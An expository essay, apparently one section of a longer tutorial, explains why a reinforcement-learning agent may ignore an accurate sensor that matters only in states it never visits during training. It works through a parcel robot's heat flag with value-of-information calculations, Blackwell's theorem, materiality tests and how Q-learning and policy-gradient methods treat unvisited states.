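# Observations that tell a learning agent something only in states it never visits

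## What the problem is, with an example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program or a program-controlled robot) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A designer decides what the agent observes, and often adds an observation because it tracks something important, such as the temperature of a motor. Sometimes the agent learns the same behaviour as it would have without the new observation, even when the sensor is accurate and the learning algorithm is sound. One cause is that the observation varies, or matters, only in situations the agent never meets during training.

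A walking robot carries parcels around a building. At each step it walks fast or slowly. When its motor is cool, a fast step earns a reward of 2 and a slow step earns 1. When the motor is hot, a fast step risks damage and earns -2, while a slow step still earns 1. The designer adds a heat flag, a signal that reads "hot" or "cool" and is right 90% of the time in both conditions. The robot trains in short sessions in a cool room, and the motor never gets hot.

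Suppose the designer trains two such robots, one with the flag and one without. Both learn to walk fast all the time, which is best when the motor is always cool. The flag does vary, because one reading in ten is wrongly "hot", but slowing down at those readings would reduce the average reward per step from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. In a building where the motor was hot half the time, the flag would be useful. A robot that slowed down at every "hot" reading would average 1.3 per step there, compared with 1 for always walking slowly and 0 for always walking fast.

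These numbers are invented, but roboticists have had a very similar problem. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation, in 20-second episodes, and gave it the temperatures of the robot's twelve motors. They noted that without a payload or a steady outside force the motors "rarely reach the overheat threshold", so they added loads and started episodes with the motors already near or above the limit. A calculation by Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, shows how little of the heating appears in a short episode. An extra 10 watts of heating in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but by roughly twenty degrees if the robot keeps walking that way until the temperature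 settles.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The environment state is the full situation of the world at a given moment. For the parcel robot, it includes the true temperature of the motor, the position of each leg, the slope of the floor and whatever is around the next corner. The agent does not see all this. At each step it receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop in which the agent takes an action, the environment produces an observation in response, and the agent acts again. Each step also has a reward, a number that represents the designer's preferences, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

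One observation rarely contains everything the agent needs, so the agent keeps a summary of what it has observed and done. This is the agent state, the information from which the agent chooses its actions. Tao, White and Machado (2022), in *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs*, write it as an update rule,

x(t+1) = u( x(t), a(t), o(t+1) ),

where x is the agent state, a the action, o the observation and u the function that combines them. A simple version is frame stacking, in which the agent keeps its current observation and the three before it. With frame stacking the parcel robot's agent state would hold four sets of joint angles, four speeds and four readings of the heat flag. If the flag's errors are independent from step to step, a cool motor produces four "hot" readings in a row only once in 10,000 times, and a hot motor does so about two times in three. The agent state can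 therefore hold much better evidence about the motor than any single observation does. In the cool training room this makes no difference, because walking fast is best whatever the four readings are.

Real agent states are larger but are built the same way. Qian and colleagues' robot receives 57 numbers per step, including the commanded speed, the joint positions and velocities, the previous action and the motor temperatures. A neural network condenses the last six observations into sixteen numbers plus an estimate of the robot's velocity, and the controller acts on these and the current observation.

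Extra inputs often help. Tao and colleagues cite high-altitude balloons that received a measure of how uncertain the wind was, and a curling robot that received the errors of its earlier throws to help it cope with changing ice. The likely difference from the heat flag is that wind and ice vary during normal operation, so the agent meets many situations in which the extra input affects what it should do next.

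A policy is the rule that maps the agent state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. Each policy also has a visited distribution, which *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) defines as the proportion of time the agent spends in each environment state as the number of episodes goes to infinity. This distribution depends on both the environment and the policy. For example, a robot that never climbs a ramp has no ramp-climbing states in its visited distribution, even if the building has many ramps.

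### Three conditions

With these terms it is possible to state the problem exactly. An added signal falls under it when:

1. Under some broad distribution of environment states, the signal is informative about a quantity that matters for reward.
2. Under the visited distribution, the signal is constant, or it varies without changing which action is best.
3. The agent therefore learns the same behaviour with the signal as without it.

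The same signal can be informative or useless depending on the distribution of states. The usual measure of informativeness is mutual information, the average number of bits by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the motor is hot half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it is hot or cool, and one reading of the heat flag removes about 0.53 bits of it on average. If the motor is always cool, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the same flag provides no information.

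The "therefore" in the third condition holds strictly only for an ideal learner, and only for behaviour in the states that the agent visits. A real learning algorithm has to fit every input it receives, and an input can interfere with learning. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) reports on 110 agents trained to inspect a spacecraft. Some added sensors led to better and more consistent behaviour, but a sensor that counted the points inspected so far hindered learning and produced worse policies. The choice of reference frame, meaning the coordinates in which the agent receives positions, had very little effect. This probably has nothing to do with unvisited states, since new coordinates mostly re-express information the agent already had. Unchanged behaviour follows from the three conditions, but it also has other causes.

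Predictability is one of them. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) withheld observations from trained controllers for seven simulated tasks. On three object-handling tasks, performance hardly fell when the robot sensed its surroundings only once, at the start. They conclude that sensory information is "surprisingly rarely task-critical" in many common set-ups. The simulations had no randomness, so a good controller could predict most of what the sensors would have reported, even though the observations varied. The parcel robot's motor temperature, by contrast, does not vary in any way that matters, so a robot trained on it has had no practice responding to changes that do.

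The problem has no standard name. The closest published statement of it is an example by Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*. Their agent crosses a small grid and observes eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row. Once the agent has learned that route, it can ignore the row digit because "the bottom row is never visited". They also prove more generally that an agent following one particular policy never needs more observation variables than an agent that must be ready for every state, and that it sometimes needs fewer, or even none if its policy is to stay put.

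The paper is mainly about policy confounding, the misleading correlations that an agent's own policy creates among its observations and rewards. In its example, the row digit was part of the observation from the start, whereas a designer who adds a heat flag is introducing a new observation. The same reasoning still seems to apply: if an agent can ignore an observation without losing reward under its current policy, then adding that observation gives it no reason to change that policy.

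### What "proxy" means

The heat flag is a proxy signal, an observation that stands in for a quantity the agent cannot observe directly. "Proxy" has two other common uses in related work, which can cause confusion.

A proxy goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a substitute reward that correlates with the intended objective on the training distribution but diverges from it elsewhere. If every parcel in training is addressed to the loading bay, a delivery robot may learn to go to the loading bay, when its designer wanted it to take parcels to their addresses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a training level (one configuration of the training environment) "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also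 optimal for the true goal. Such levels never supply a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal.

This resembles the heat flag case, since in both cases training lacks the situations that would make a difference. But the flag is a signal the parcel robot receives, not a goal it pursues, so the robot can ignore the flag and still pursue exactly the goal its designer intended.

Lu and colleagues use "environment proxy" in another sense, to mean a simplified object that the designer chooses for the agent to retain knowledge about, because a complex environment contains far more information than an agent can store. In the video-game agents they discuss, this object is a function that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the agent retains only what the screen images reveal about that function. (They use a separate term, "learning target", for what the agent should actively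 seek to find out.) An environment proxy in this sense sets priorities for learning and is not a sensor reading. It still suggests one way an agent could lose the information in a heat flag. If the flag has no bearing on the rewards the agent is learning to estimate, the agent's priorities give it no reason to keep that information.

### Why states go unvisited

The parcel robot's motor stays cool because the designer chose a room and session length in which no sequence of steps could heat it. In a different building with long sessions, a steep ramp heats the motor of any robot that climbs it, but a level corridor is quicker. After some early wandering, the robot settles on the corridor, and from then on its motor is always cool. The training environment contains hot states, but the robot's own choices avoid them.

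Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if at least one policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training, and unreachable otherwise. A hot motor is reachable with the ramp in the building, but unreachable in the short sessions in the cool room. Suau and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in terms of later performance. They use "out-of-trajectory generalization" to mean coping with unfamiliar paths through the same environment, and distinguish it from the more familiar problem of coping with a changed environment.

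The distinction matters in practice because random exploration can send a robot up the ramp, but it cannot heat a motor when sessions are too short. The training histories also differ, since a robot that now keeps to the corridor probably climbed the ramp a few times early on and may have begun to learn what the flag was good for. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the policy shapes the observations the agent continues to learn from. In the ramp building, this means that the more firmly the robot prefers the corridor, the less experience it gathers in which the flag would help.

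The avoidance is not a mistake either. Lu and colleagues consider an environment where a large fraction of situations carry heavy negative rewards, and conclude that an agent should stay away from those situations and not make sacrifices to learn how they work. This is surely right for collecting reward in that environment.

This is less reassuring for safety. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) defines a danger state as one that lies within a few steps of a catastrophe and that an optimal policy rarely or never visits. As training continues, states that the learned policy does not encounter shrink to a vanishing share of the data, and a neural network can forget what it learned about them. The paper is concerned with agents that drift back into old disasters and does not study added sensors, but its reasoning extends easily to warning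 signals. A designer installs a heat flag or a collision alarm to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, so the signal is most informative in and near the dangerous states. As training makes the agent better at avoiding those states, the agent learns less about what the signal means.

This isn't true of every warning. The reading on a finely scaled thermometer may rise and fall during ordinary work, well below the danger point, and the robot can learn to use it if the best way of walking depends on those small changes. But where the signal matters only near the limit, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good behaviour later, because a longer job or a heavier load can bring the robot to the limit. Qian and colleagues put 3 kg on the back of a real robot whose controller had been trained without any reward for keeping its motors cool, and a knee motor overheated in about seven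 minutes. Ségas and colleagues tested a different robot with a 5 kg load, and under the learned controller they used for comparison, it walked for 19 minutes before its motors shut down.

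## Why an informative signal can be worth nothing

In a room where the motor never gets hot, the heat flag carries no information, so we shouldn't expect it to change how the robot walks. More surprisingly, a signal can carry a good deal of information and still add nothing to the reward a robot can earn. How much a signal reduces uncertainty and how much reward an agent gains by acting on it both depend on how often each environment state occurs, but in different ways.

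### Bits and rewards

For a hidden quantity X, such as whether the motor is hot, and a signal Y, the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty in bits before the reading, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. If X is a yes-or-no quantity with probability p of "yes", its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the information in a reading depends on p. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) makes this dependence explicit by defining the information in an experiment relative to a prior distribution, the probabilities before the experiment. Lindley applied the measure to experiments that aim at knowledge rather than a decision.

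A robot does have decisions to make. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from being able to act on the signal:

V = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[r(a, X) | y] − max_a E[r(a, X)].

The robot picks the best action a after each reading y in the first term, and picks one action without any reading in the second. If the same action is best for every reading, the two terms are equal and V is zero, however many bits the signal carries.

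An agent that collects information for its own sake can lose reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyses agents that score each action by the reward plus the information they expect from it. When such an agent must also learn how its observations arise, it can prefer a worse action because it yields many distinct observations. Its loss then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as long as the environment has enough distinct states to keep supplying new observations.

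### The heat flag with two gears

Suppose the parcel robot has two gears, and the penalty for damage is larger than before. The fast gear gives a reward of 1 per step if the motor is cool and −4 if it is hot. The slow gear gives 0.6 either way. The motor is hot in a fraction p of steps. The robot's only information about the temperature is p and one reading of the flag, which is right 90% of the time.

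Without the flag, the fast gear earns (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average. The slow gear earns 0.6, so it is better when p exceeds 0.08.

A reading changes the probability that the motor is hot. By Bayes' rule,

P(hot | flag reads "hot") = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)),

P(hot | flag reads "cool") = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

People often misjudge how likely someone who tests positive is to have a medical condition, because they look only at the accuracy of the test. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the example of a condition that affects 1% of people and a test that is right 95% of the time. Someone who tests positive still probably does not have the condition.

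The flag is worth something only if a "hot" reading puts the probability that the motor is hot above 0.08 and a "cool" reading puts it below. The first condition is 0.9p > 0.08 × (0.1 + 0.8p), which gives p > 0.0096. The second is 0.1p < 0.08 × (0.9 − 0.8p), which gives p < 0.439. So the flag is worth zero if the motor is hot in fewer than about 0.96% of steps, because the robot should use the fast gear even when the flag reads "hot". It is also worth zero if the motor is hot in more than about 43.9% of steps, because the robot should use the slow gear even when the flag reads "cool".

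Between these limits it can be worth a lot. At p = 5%, the best the robot can do without the flag is to stay in the fast gear and earn 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 per step. With the flag, it changes down at every "hot" reading:

- The flag reads "hot" in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of steps, and the slow gear contributes 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.084.
- In 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of steps the motor is cool and the flag reads "cool", and the fast gear contributes 0.855.
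- In 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of steps the motor is hot but the flag reads "cool", and the fast gear costs 0.005 × 4 = 0.02.

The total is 0.919, so the flag is worth 0.169 per step. The table compares this with what the flag is worth at other values of p, and with what an exact thermometer is worth.

| Motor hot | Information in one flag reading | P(hot) after "hot" | P(hot) after "cool" | Value of the flag per step | Value of an exact thermometer |
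|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% of steps | 0.0025 bits | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.0046 |
| 5% of steps | 0.115 bits | 32% | 0.6% | 0.169 | 0.23 |
| 50% of steps | 0.531 bits | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.20 |

The flag carries more than four times as much information when the probability of a hot motor is 50% as when it is 5%, yet at 50% it is worth nothing. A "cool" reading lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, but the fast gear is the better choice only below 8%, and at 10% it would earn only 0.5. The flag is worth most, about 0.294 per step, when the probability is exactly 8%, because the two gears are equally good without it and every reading makes one of them better.

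A reading can carry information without increasing the reward the robot can expect. Plotted against the probability that the motor is hot, the best attainable reward slopes down in a straight line to 0.6 at 8% and is flat after that. A reading replaces the original probability with one of two new ones, which always average out to the original. If the original is 5%, for instance, the reading has a 14% chance of raising it to 32% and an 86% chance of lowering it to 0.6%, which averages to 5%. The robot gains only if the two new probabilities fall on opposite sides of the bend at 8%. If they fall on the same side, the average reward doesn't change, because the line is straight there. Entropy still falls on average, because it is curved everywhere and any spread in the probabilities reduces it.

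Doctors reason the same way about whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two limits that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for an imperfect test. A doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower limit, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that a negative result still leaves the probability above the treatment threshold. The patient gets the same treatment whatever the result, even if the test is a good one.

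### Rare is not the same as never

The flag is worthless in both the "never" and "0.1% of steps" rows, but for different reasons. At 0.1%, a single reading is too weak. If the flag's errors are independent and the motor stays in the same condition for a few steps, two "hot" readings in a row raise the probability that the motor is hot to 7.5%, just short of the threshold, and three raise it to about 42%. A robot whose agent state holds the last three readings can therefore benefit from a flag that is useless to a robot that holds only the latest reading. Likewise, in the 50% case, one reading alone is worth nothing, but two together are worth about 0.139 per step. When the motor is never hot, no number of readings helps, because the prior probability is zero and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero.

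The value of a signal also depends on what else the robot observes. Suppose the robot spends 2% of its steps on a ramp, where the motor is hot 5% of the time, and the motor is never hot anywhere else. Overall, the motor is hot in 0.1% of steps. A single flag reading is worth nothing to a robot that cannot tell where it is, but a robot that can recognise the ramp gains 0.169 on each step there, or about 0.0034 per step overall. The relevant p is therefore the probability given the rest of the robot's agent state, rather than the average over all its steps. A designer who calculates a signal's value from the overall frequency of danger may reject a useful signal.

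### More information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

A flag that does not help at least does no harm to a robot that uses it well. For exact observations, Poh and Horvitz (1997), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove this in one line:

Σ_x p(x) · max_a u(a, x) ≥ max_a Σ_x p(x) · u(a, x),

where u is the utility, or reward, of action a in condition x. Choosing the best action separately for each condition cannot come out worse than choosing one action for all of them, since the robot could always choose that same action each time.

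They also prove that if a proxy signal is related to the reward only through some underlying quantity, then knowing that quantity exactly is worth at least as much as the signal. The heat flag is related to the reward only through the motor's temperature, so the last column of the table is an upper limit on the value of the flag and of every other temperature sensor. In the cool room that limit is zero, so replacing the flag with a better one cannot help there, although a designer may well try that first after adding a sensor and seeing no change.

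The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem, about any two sources of information, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). It uses the idea of a garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce its readings by randomly altering the other's readings, without looking at the true state. For example, flipping one in eight of the heat flag's readings at random turns a flag that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on signals A and B:

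1. B is a garbling of A.
2. Every strategy that is achievable with B is also achievable with A.
3. Every decision-maker who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule weakly prefers A to B, whatever their prior and whatever they stand to lose.

Having no flag is an extreme garbling that replaces every reading with the same word, so an ideal decision-maker never does worse with the flag than without it. But "weakly prefers" allows for indifference, and a robot whose motor is hot half the time is indifferent to having a single reading.

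For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the situation. Suppose flag A never gives a false alarm but misses a hot motor half the time, while flag B never misses a hot motor but gives a false alarm half the time when the motor is cool. With the two gears and a motor that is hot 5% of the time, A is worth 0.115 per step and B only 0.04. If the motor is hot half the time, A is worth nothing and B is worth 0.1, although both carry about 0.311 bits of information, so ranking the sensors by bits alone would not identify the better one.

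All this assumes that the decision-maker picks the best action after every reading. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) emphasise that Blackwell's guarantee relies on this assumption. They consider data used by someone who follows a fixed rule, such as a regulator with a prescribed statistical test, or by a trained prediction model that no longer changes. Under a fixed rule, more informative data can do harm. For example, if the motor is hot in 0.1% of steps, a robot that always changes down when the flag reads "hot" earns about 0.959 per step, while one that ignores the flag and stays in the fast gear earns 0.995.

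Iqbal and Rainforth split a decision rule's expected loss into two parts: the loss that would remain if the decision-maker always chose the best action, and the extra loss from the rule's departures from that action. Blackwell's theorem covers only the first part. It limits how much a new sensor can help, but a particular trained policy may benefit much less.

### Observations that cannot matter

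A designer with a dozen candidate sensors would like to discard some before estimating any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a test for this. They call an observation material if removing it lowers the highest expected utility that any policy can attain:

V*(without the observation) < V*(with the observation).

By this definition, a single reading of the heat flag is material when the motor is hot 5% of the time and immaterial when it is hot half the time. The test for a variable the agent does not yet observe is whether it would be material if added to the observations.

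The test uses a diagram of the decision problem, with arrows from causes to effects and from each observation to the decision it can inform. In the robot's diagram, arrows run from the motor's temperature to the flag and to the reward, from the flag to the choice of gear, and from the choice of gear to the reward.

A rule called d-separation shows whether one variable could provide information about another, given what the agent already knows. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction unless the path is closed. In a chain such as slope → motor temperature → damage, knowing the temperature closes the path, because the slope then adds nothing about the damage. Knowing a common cause also closes the path. For example, the readings of two thermometers on one motor help predict each other only until the true temperature is known. A common effect keeps the path closed until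 the agent observes that effect or one of its consequences. For example, a robot may shut down because of a hot motor or a flat battery, and these causes may be unrelated. Once the agent knows that the robot has shut down, learning that the battery is full makes a hot motor more likely.

An observation fails the test, and so cannot matter, if every path from it to the rewards that the decision can affect is closed, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The heat flag passes because its path to the reward through the motor's temperature is open as long as the robot doesn't observe that temperature. If the robot also had an exact thermometer, the flag would fail. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a program predicts students' university grades from their gender and the high school they attended. High school passes because it affects the quality of a student's education,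 while gender fails because it has no effect on grades in this imaginary group.

An observation that fails the test is useless, but one that passes may be useless too. Everitt and colleagues show that no test based on the arrows alone could rule out more observations. They prove this by constructing, for any observation that passes, a set of probabilities and utilities that fits the diagram and makes the observation material. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, illustrate the idea with a fair coin. The agent earns 1 for naming the side the coin landed on and 0 otherwise, so seeing the coin raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1. If the coin always lands heads, the diagram is the same, but the agent can earn 1 without looking.

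The writer of the proof can choose convenient probabilities, but a robot's designer has to accept the building's. The heat flag's arrows are the same whether the motor is never hot, sometimes hot or hot half the time, so the test gives the same result in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues note that their results do not help with finer comparisons, such as the relative strength of two incentives. The test is good for discarding sensors, because one that fails is useless in every building to which the diagram applies, whatever the training conditions. But a sensor that passes could still be worthless under the distribution of states the robot visits.

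This version of the test covers a single decision. When an agent makes several, removing one useless observation can make another useless, so one has to repeat the test until it removes nothing more. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the observations removed this way are worthless. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the converse, that any remaining observation of the environment is valuable for some compatible probabilities and utilities. Their proof applies to "soluble" problems, in which the agent can choose each decision rule optimally without knowing what rules it followed earlier. This condition holds for any agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions.

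The proof does not cover observations of the agent's own past decisions, and the test is not complete for them. A past decision may pass the test even though remembering it is never worth anything, because the agent could make the same choice every time. For problems that are not soluble, Carey and colleagues proved that one condition of a stronger test is necessary, but left open whether the whole stronger test is complete.

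The value of information can also be hard to compute in a problem with many decisions. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines a general measure of the largest gain that extra information can bring, and proves that computing it for perfect information is NP-complete, even for an agent that forgets nothing. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Why a better response to unvisited states earns nothing

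For a learning agent, how often the motor is hot depends on the policy as well as the building, so we can no longer treat p as fixed. Much of the problem arises because two policies that agree in every agent state that the first one reaches produce the same trajectories, and so earn the same expected total reward over an episode, called the expected return.

A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode, with its environment states s, observations o, actions a and rewards r. The agent state x at each step follows from the observations and actions so far. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is

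P_π(τ) = P(s(0), o(0)) × Π_t π(a(t) | x(t)) × P(s(t+1), o(t+1), r(t+1) | s(t), a(t)),

where Π_t indicates that the two factors after it are multiplied together for every step t.

Let π′ be a second policy that gives every action the same probability as π does in each agent state that π has a non-zero chance of reaching. Any trajectory that π can produce passes only through these states, so the factors π(a | x) in its probability are the same for both policies. The other factors describe the environment and do not depend on the policy, so the trajectory has the same probability under π′ as under π. The probabilities of all the trajectories that π can produce add up to 1, so π′ must give every other trajectory probability 0. Both policies therefore produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, and their expected returns are equal.

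The usual recursive definition of a policy's value, which Kandemir and Çelikok also use, leads to the same conclusion. The value of a state is the reward there plus the average value of the states that may come next, weighted by probability. States that cannot come next have a weight of zero, so it makes no difference how well the policy would do in them.

Suppose the robot in the cool room has an exact heat flag, one that never gives a false alarm. The robot then never receives a "hot" reading. A policy that would change down at "hot" and one that would stay in the fast gear until the motor burned out both earn exactly 1 per step, so the reward doesn't favour the sensible one. The original flag does give false alarms, so the robot visits some agent states with a "hot" reading, and it loses 0.04 per step if it changes down at every such reading. If it waits for four "hot" readings in a row,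 it loses only 0.00004 per step, which could easily disappear in the noise of training.

The result only requires the policies to agree in the states that the first policy reaches. To reach a new state, an agent therefore has to act differently in a state it already visits, because changing what it would do in the new state can't get it there. Random exploration does this, and while the agent explores, the states it reaches by accident count as visited. The equality is exact once exploration stops, or if exploration never reaches a state where the motor is hot.

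### Informative, material, valuable to the present policy

A signal is informative if it has positive mutual information with something that matters for reward, under a stated distribution. It is material if the best policy that uses it earns more than the best policy that does not. Whether it is valuable to the agent's present policy is a further question, for which there seems to be no standard term. One way to measure this is to let the agent use the signal for a single choice and then continue as before:

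G(π) = Σ_x d(x) · [ Σ_y P(y | x) · max_a Q(x, y, a) − max_a Σ_y P(y | x) · Q(x, y, a) ].

Here x is the agent state without the signal, d(x) is how often the current policy π visits it, y is the signal's reading, and Q is the expected return from taking action a once and then following π. The formula averages the earlier value of information over agent states, weighted by d(x). The result is zero if the signal is constant in every agent state the policy visits, or if it varies there without changing which action is best.

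A signal can be immaterial even though it helps the present policy. In the building with the ramp and the corridor, suppose the motor is hot in 5% of steps on the ramp. A robot that always takes the ramp earns 0.75 per step without the flag and 0.919 with it. A robot that takes the corridor earns 1 with or without the flag. The best policy uses the corridor, so the flag is immaterial, but a robot that has not yet found the corridor benefits from the flag and may learn to respond to it for a while. A signal can also be material but worth nothing to the present policy, for example when it would make a profitable shortcut safe but the robot never goes near the shortcut.

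Most learning algorithms improve a policy step by step, using experience that the policy itself generates. They can therefore respond only to how useful the signal is to the current policy. Even if a designer knows that a sensor is accurate and that the best possible policy would use it, the designer still does not know whether training will make the robot use it.

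## What the learning algorithm does with a signal that never changes

A learning algorithm needs a response to every reading a sensor can give, including readings that never occur in training. Its responses to those readings come from its initial values or from what it learned in other states. The examples below use the parcel robot with two gears. The fast gear gives a reward of 1 per step if the motor is cool and −4 if it is hot, while the slow gear gives 0.6. The examples assume that the choice of gear doesn't affect the temperature and, unless stated otherwise, that the heat flag is exact.

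### A table of values

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The simplest version keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for an agent that learns step by step from experience:

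Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s is the state the agent has just left, a is the action it took, r is the reward, and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum is the largest entry for s′ over all actions a′. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Both are between 0 and 1. All other entries keep their values.

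Suppose the robot observes only the flag, so its table has four entries, all starting at 0. Let η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After one fast step in the cool room, the entry for "cool, fast" is 0.5, and after a second it is 0.975. This entry settles at 10, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The entry for "cool, slow" settles at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, provided the robot tries the slow gear now and then, while both "hot" entries remain 0.

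They also have no effect on the rest of the table, since the update uses only the entries for the state just left and the state just reached. A robot that lacked the flag but made the same random choices would have the same two numbers throughout training. If the first "hot" reading comes after training, the two entries for that state are equal, and the choice of gear depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that takes the first of several equal actions will use the gear the programmer listed first.

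The original flag gives one false alarm in ten, so the robot sometimes sees a "hot" reading, always with a cool motor. The table entry for "hot, fast" therefore also settles at 10, and the entry for "hot, slow" settles at 9.6. The robot learns nothing about "hot" readings with the exact flag, but with the noisy one it learns to stay in the fast gear when the flag reads "hot", which is correct in the cool room and damaging anywhere the motor overheats.

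Q-learning has an accuracy guarantee for every entry in the table, but the number of steps it requires depends on the least-visited entry. Chen and colleagues present a theorem in which the steps needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of steps spent in the rarest combination of state and action. If the motor is hot in 0.1% of steps and the robot tries the slow gear in a tenth of those, μ_min is 0.0001 and 1/μ_min is 10,000. A matching lower bound shows that the algorithm is this slow in the worst case when high accuracy is required. If the motor is never hot, μ_min is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

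### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return V fastest. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this direction as

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ].

The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings than the policy's average in that state. E averages over the actions the policy takes and over its visited distribution, giving later steps less weight. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in practice the agent uses the states it visits as a sample from that distribution instead of calculating it.

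The role of the visited distribution is easiest to see when each combination of state and action has its own parameter. A softmax turns the parameters into probabilities, π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp θ(s, a′), and the derivative becomes

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a),

where d(s) is the weight of state s in the visited distribution. In the cool room d(hot) = 0, so both derivatives for the hot state are zero. If the parameters start equal, they stay equal, and the trained robot picks its gear by the toss of a coin at its first "hot" reading.

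A large advantage can partly make up for the small d(s) of a rare state. Suppose the motor is hot in 0.1% of steps and the policy still chooses each gear half the time. The advantage of the slow gear with a hot motor is 0.6 − (−1.7) = 2.3, and the advantage of the fast gear with a cool motor is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The products of the last three factors are 0.001 × 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.00115 for the hot state and 0.999 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0999 for the cool state. The cool state occurs 999 times as often, but its effect on the policy is only about 87 times as strong.

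Some methods go further and remove the factor d(s). The natural policy gradient rescales the update by a matrix that contains the same factor, so the two cancel, and the policy changes as fast in a rare state as in a common one. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that this method's convergence speed does not depend on how well the starting states of training cover the states an optimal policy visits. They also proved that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid this dependence, even with exact gradients.

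The cancellation works only if d(s) is positive. For a state with d(s) = 0, the gradient and the matching part of the matrix are both zero, and the usual convention for inverting such a matrix leaves the parameters unchanged. The theory also assumes exact advantages, but a real robot has to estimate them from experience, and it has no experience of a hot motor.

### One weight and one bias

Most agents don't have separate parameters for each state. They compute their output from the observation with parameters that all states share, so training in cool states can change the response to hot ones. The smallest example is an output wx + b, with one input x, a weight w and a bias b. If the target is t and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

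w ← w − η · (wx + b − t) · x,

b ← b − η · (wx + b − t).

If the flag sends 0 for "cool", then x is always 0 in training, so the change in w is always 0 and w keeps its initial value. Training adjusts only the bias. When the flag first sends 1, the output changes by exactly the initial value of w.

Suppose x is always 1 and the target is also 1, with w and b both starting at 0. The two updates are identical, so w and b stay equal. With a learning rate of 0.1, both are 0.1 after one step and 0.18 after two, and the remaining error shrinks by a fifth each time. Both converge to 0.5, because they must sum to 1. The model then fits its training data exactly, but if x is later 3, the output is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. A model without x would have fit the training data equally well and would still output 1.

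Nothing in the training data supports that answer over any other. Every pair of numbers with w + b = 1 fits equally well, and the starting values determine which pair gradient descent reaches. If w had started at 0.3 and b at −0.1, their difference would have stayed at 0.4, and training would have ended at 0.7 and 0.3. The output for an input of 3 would then be 2.4.

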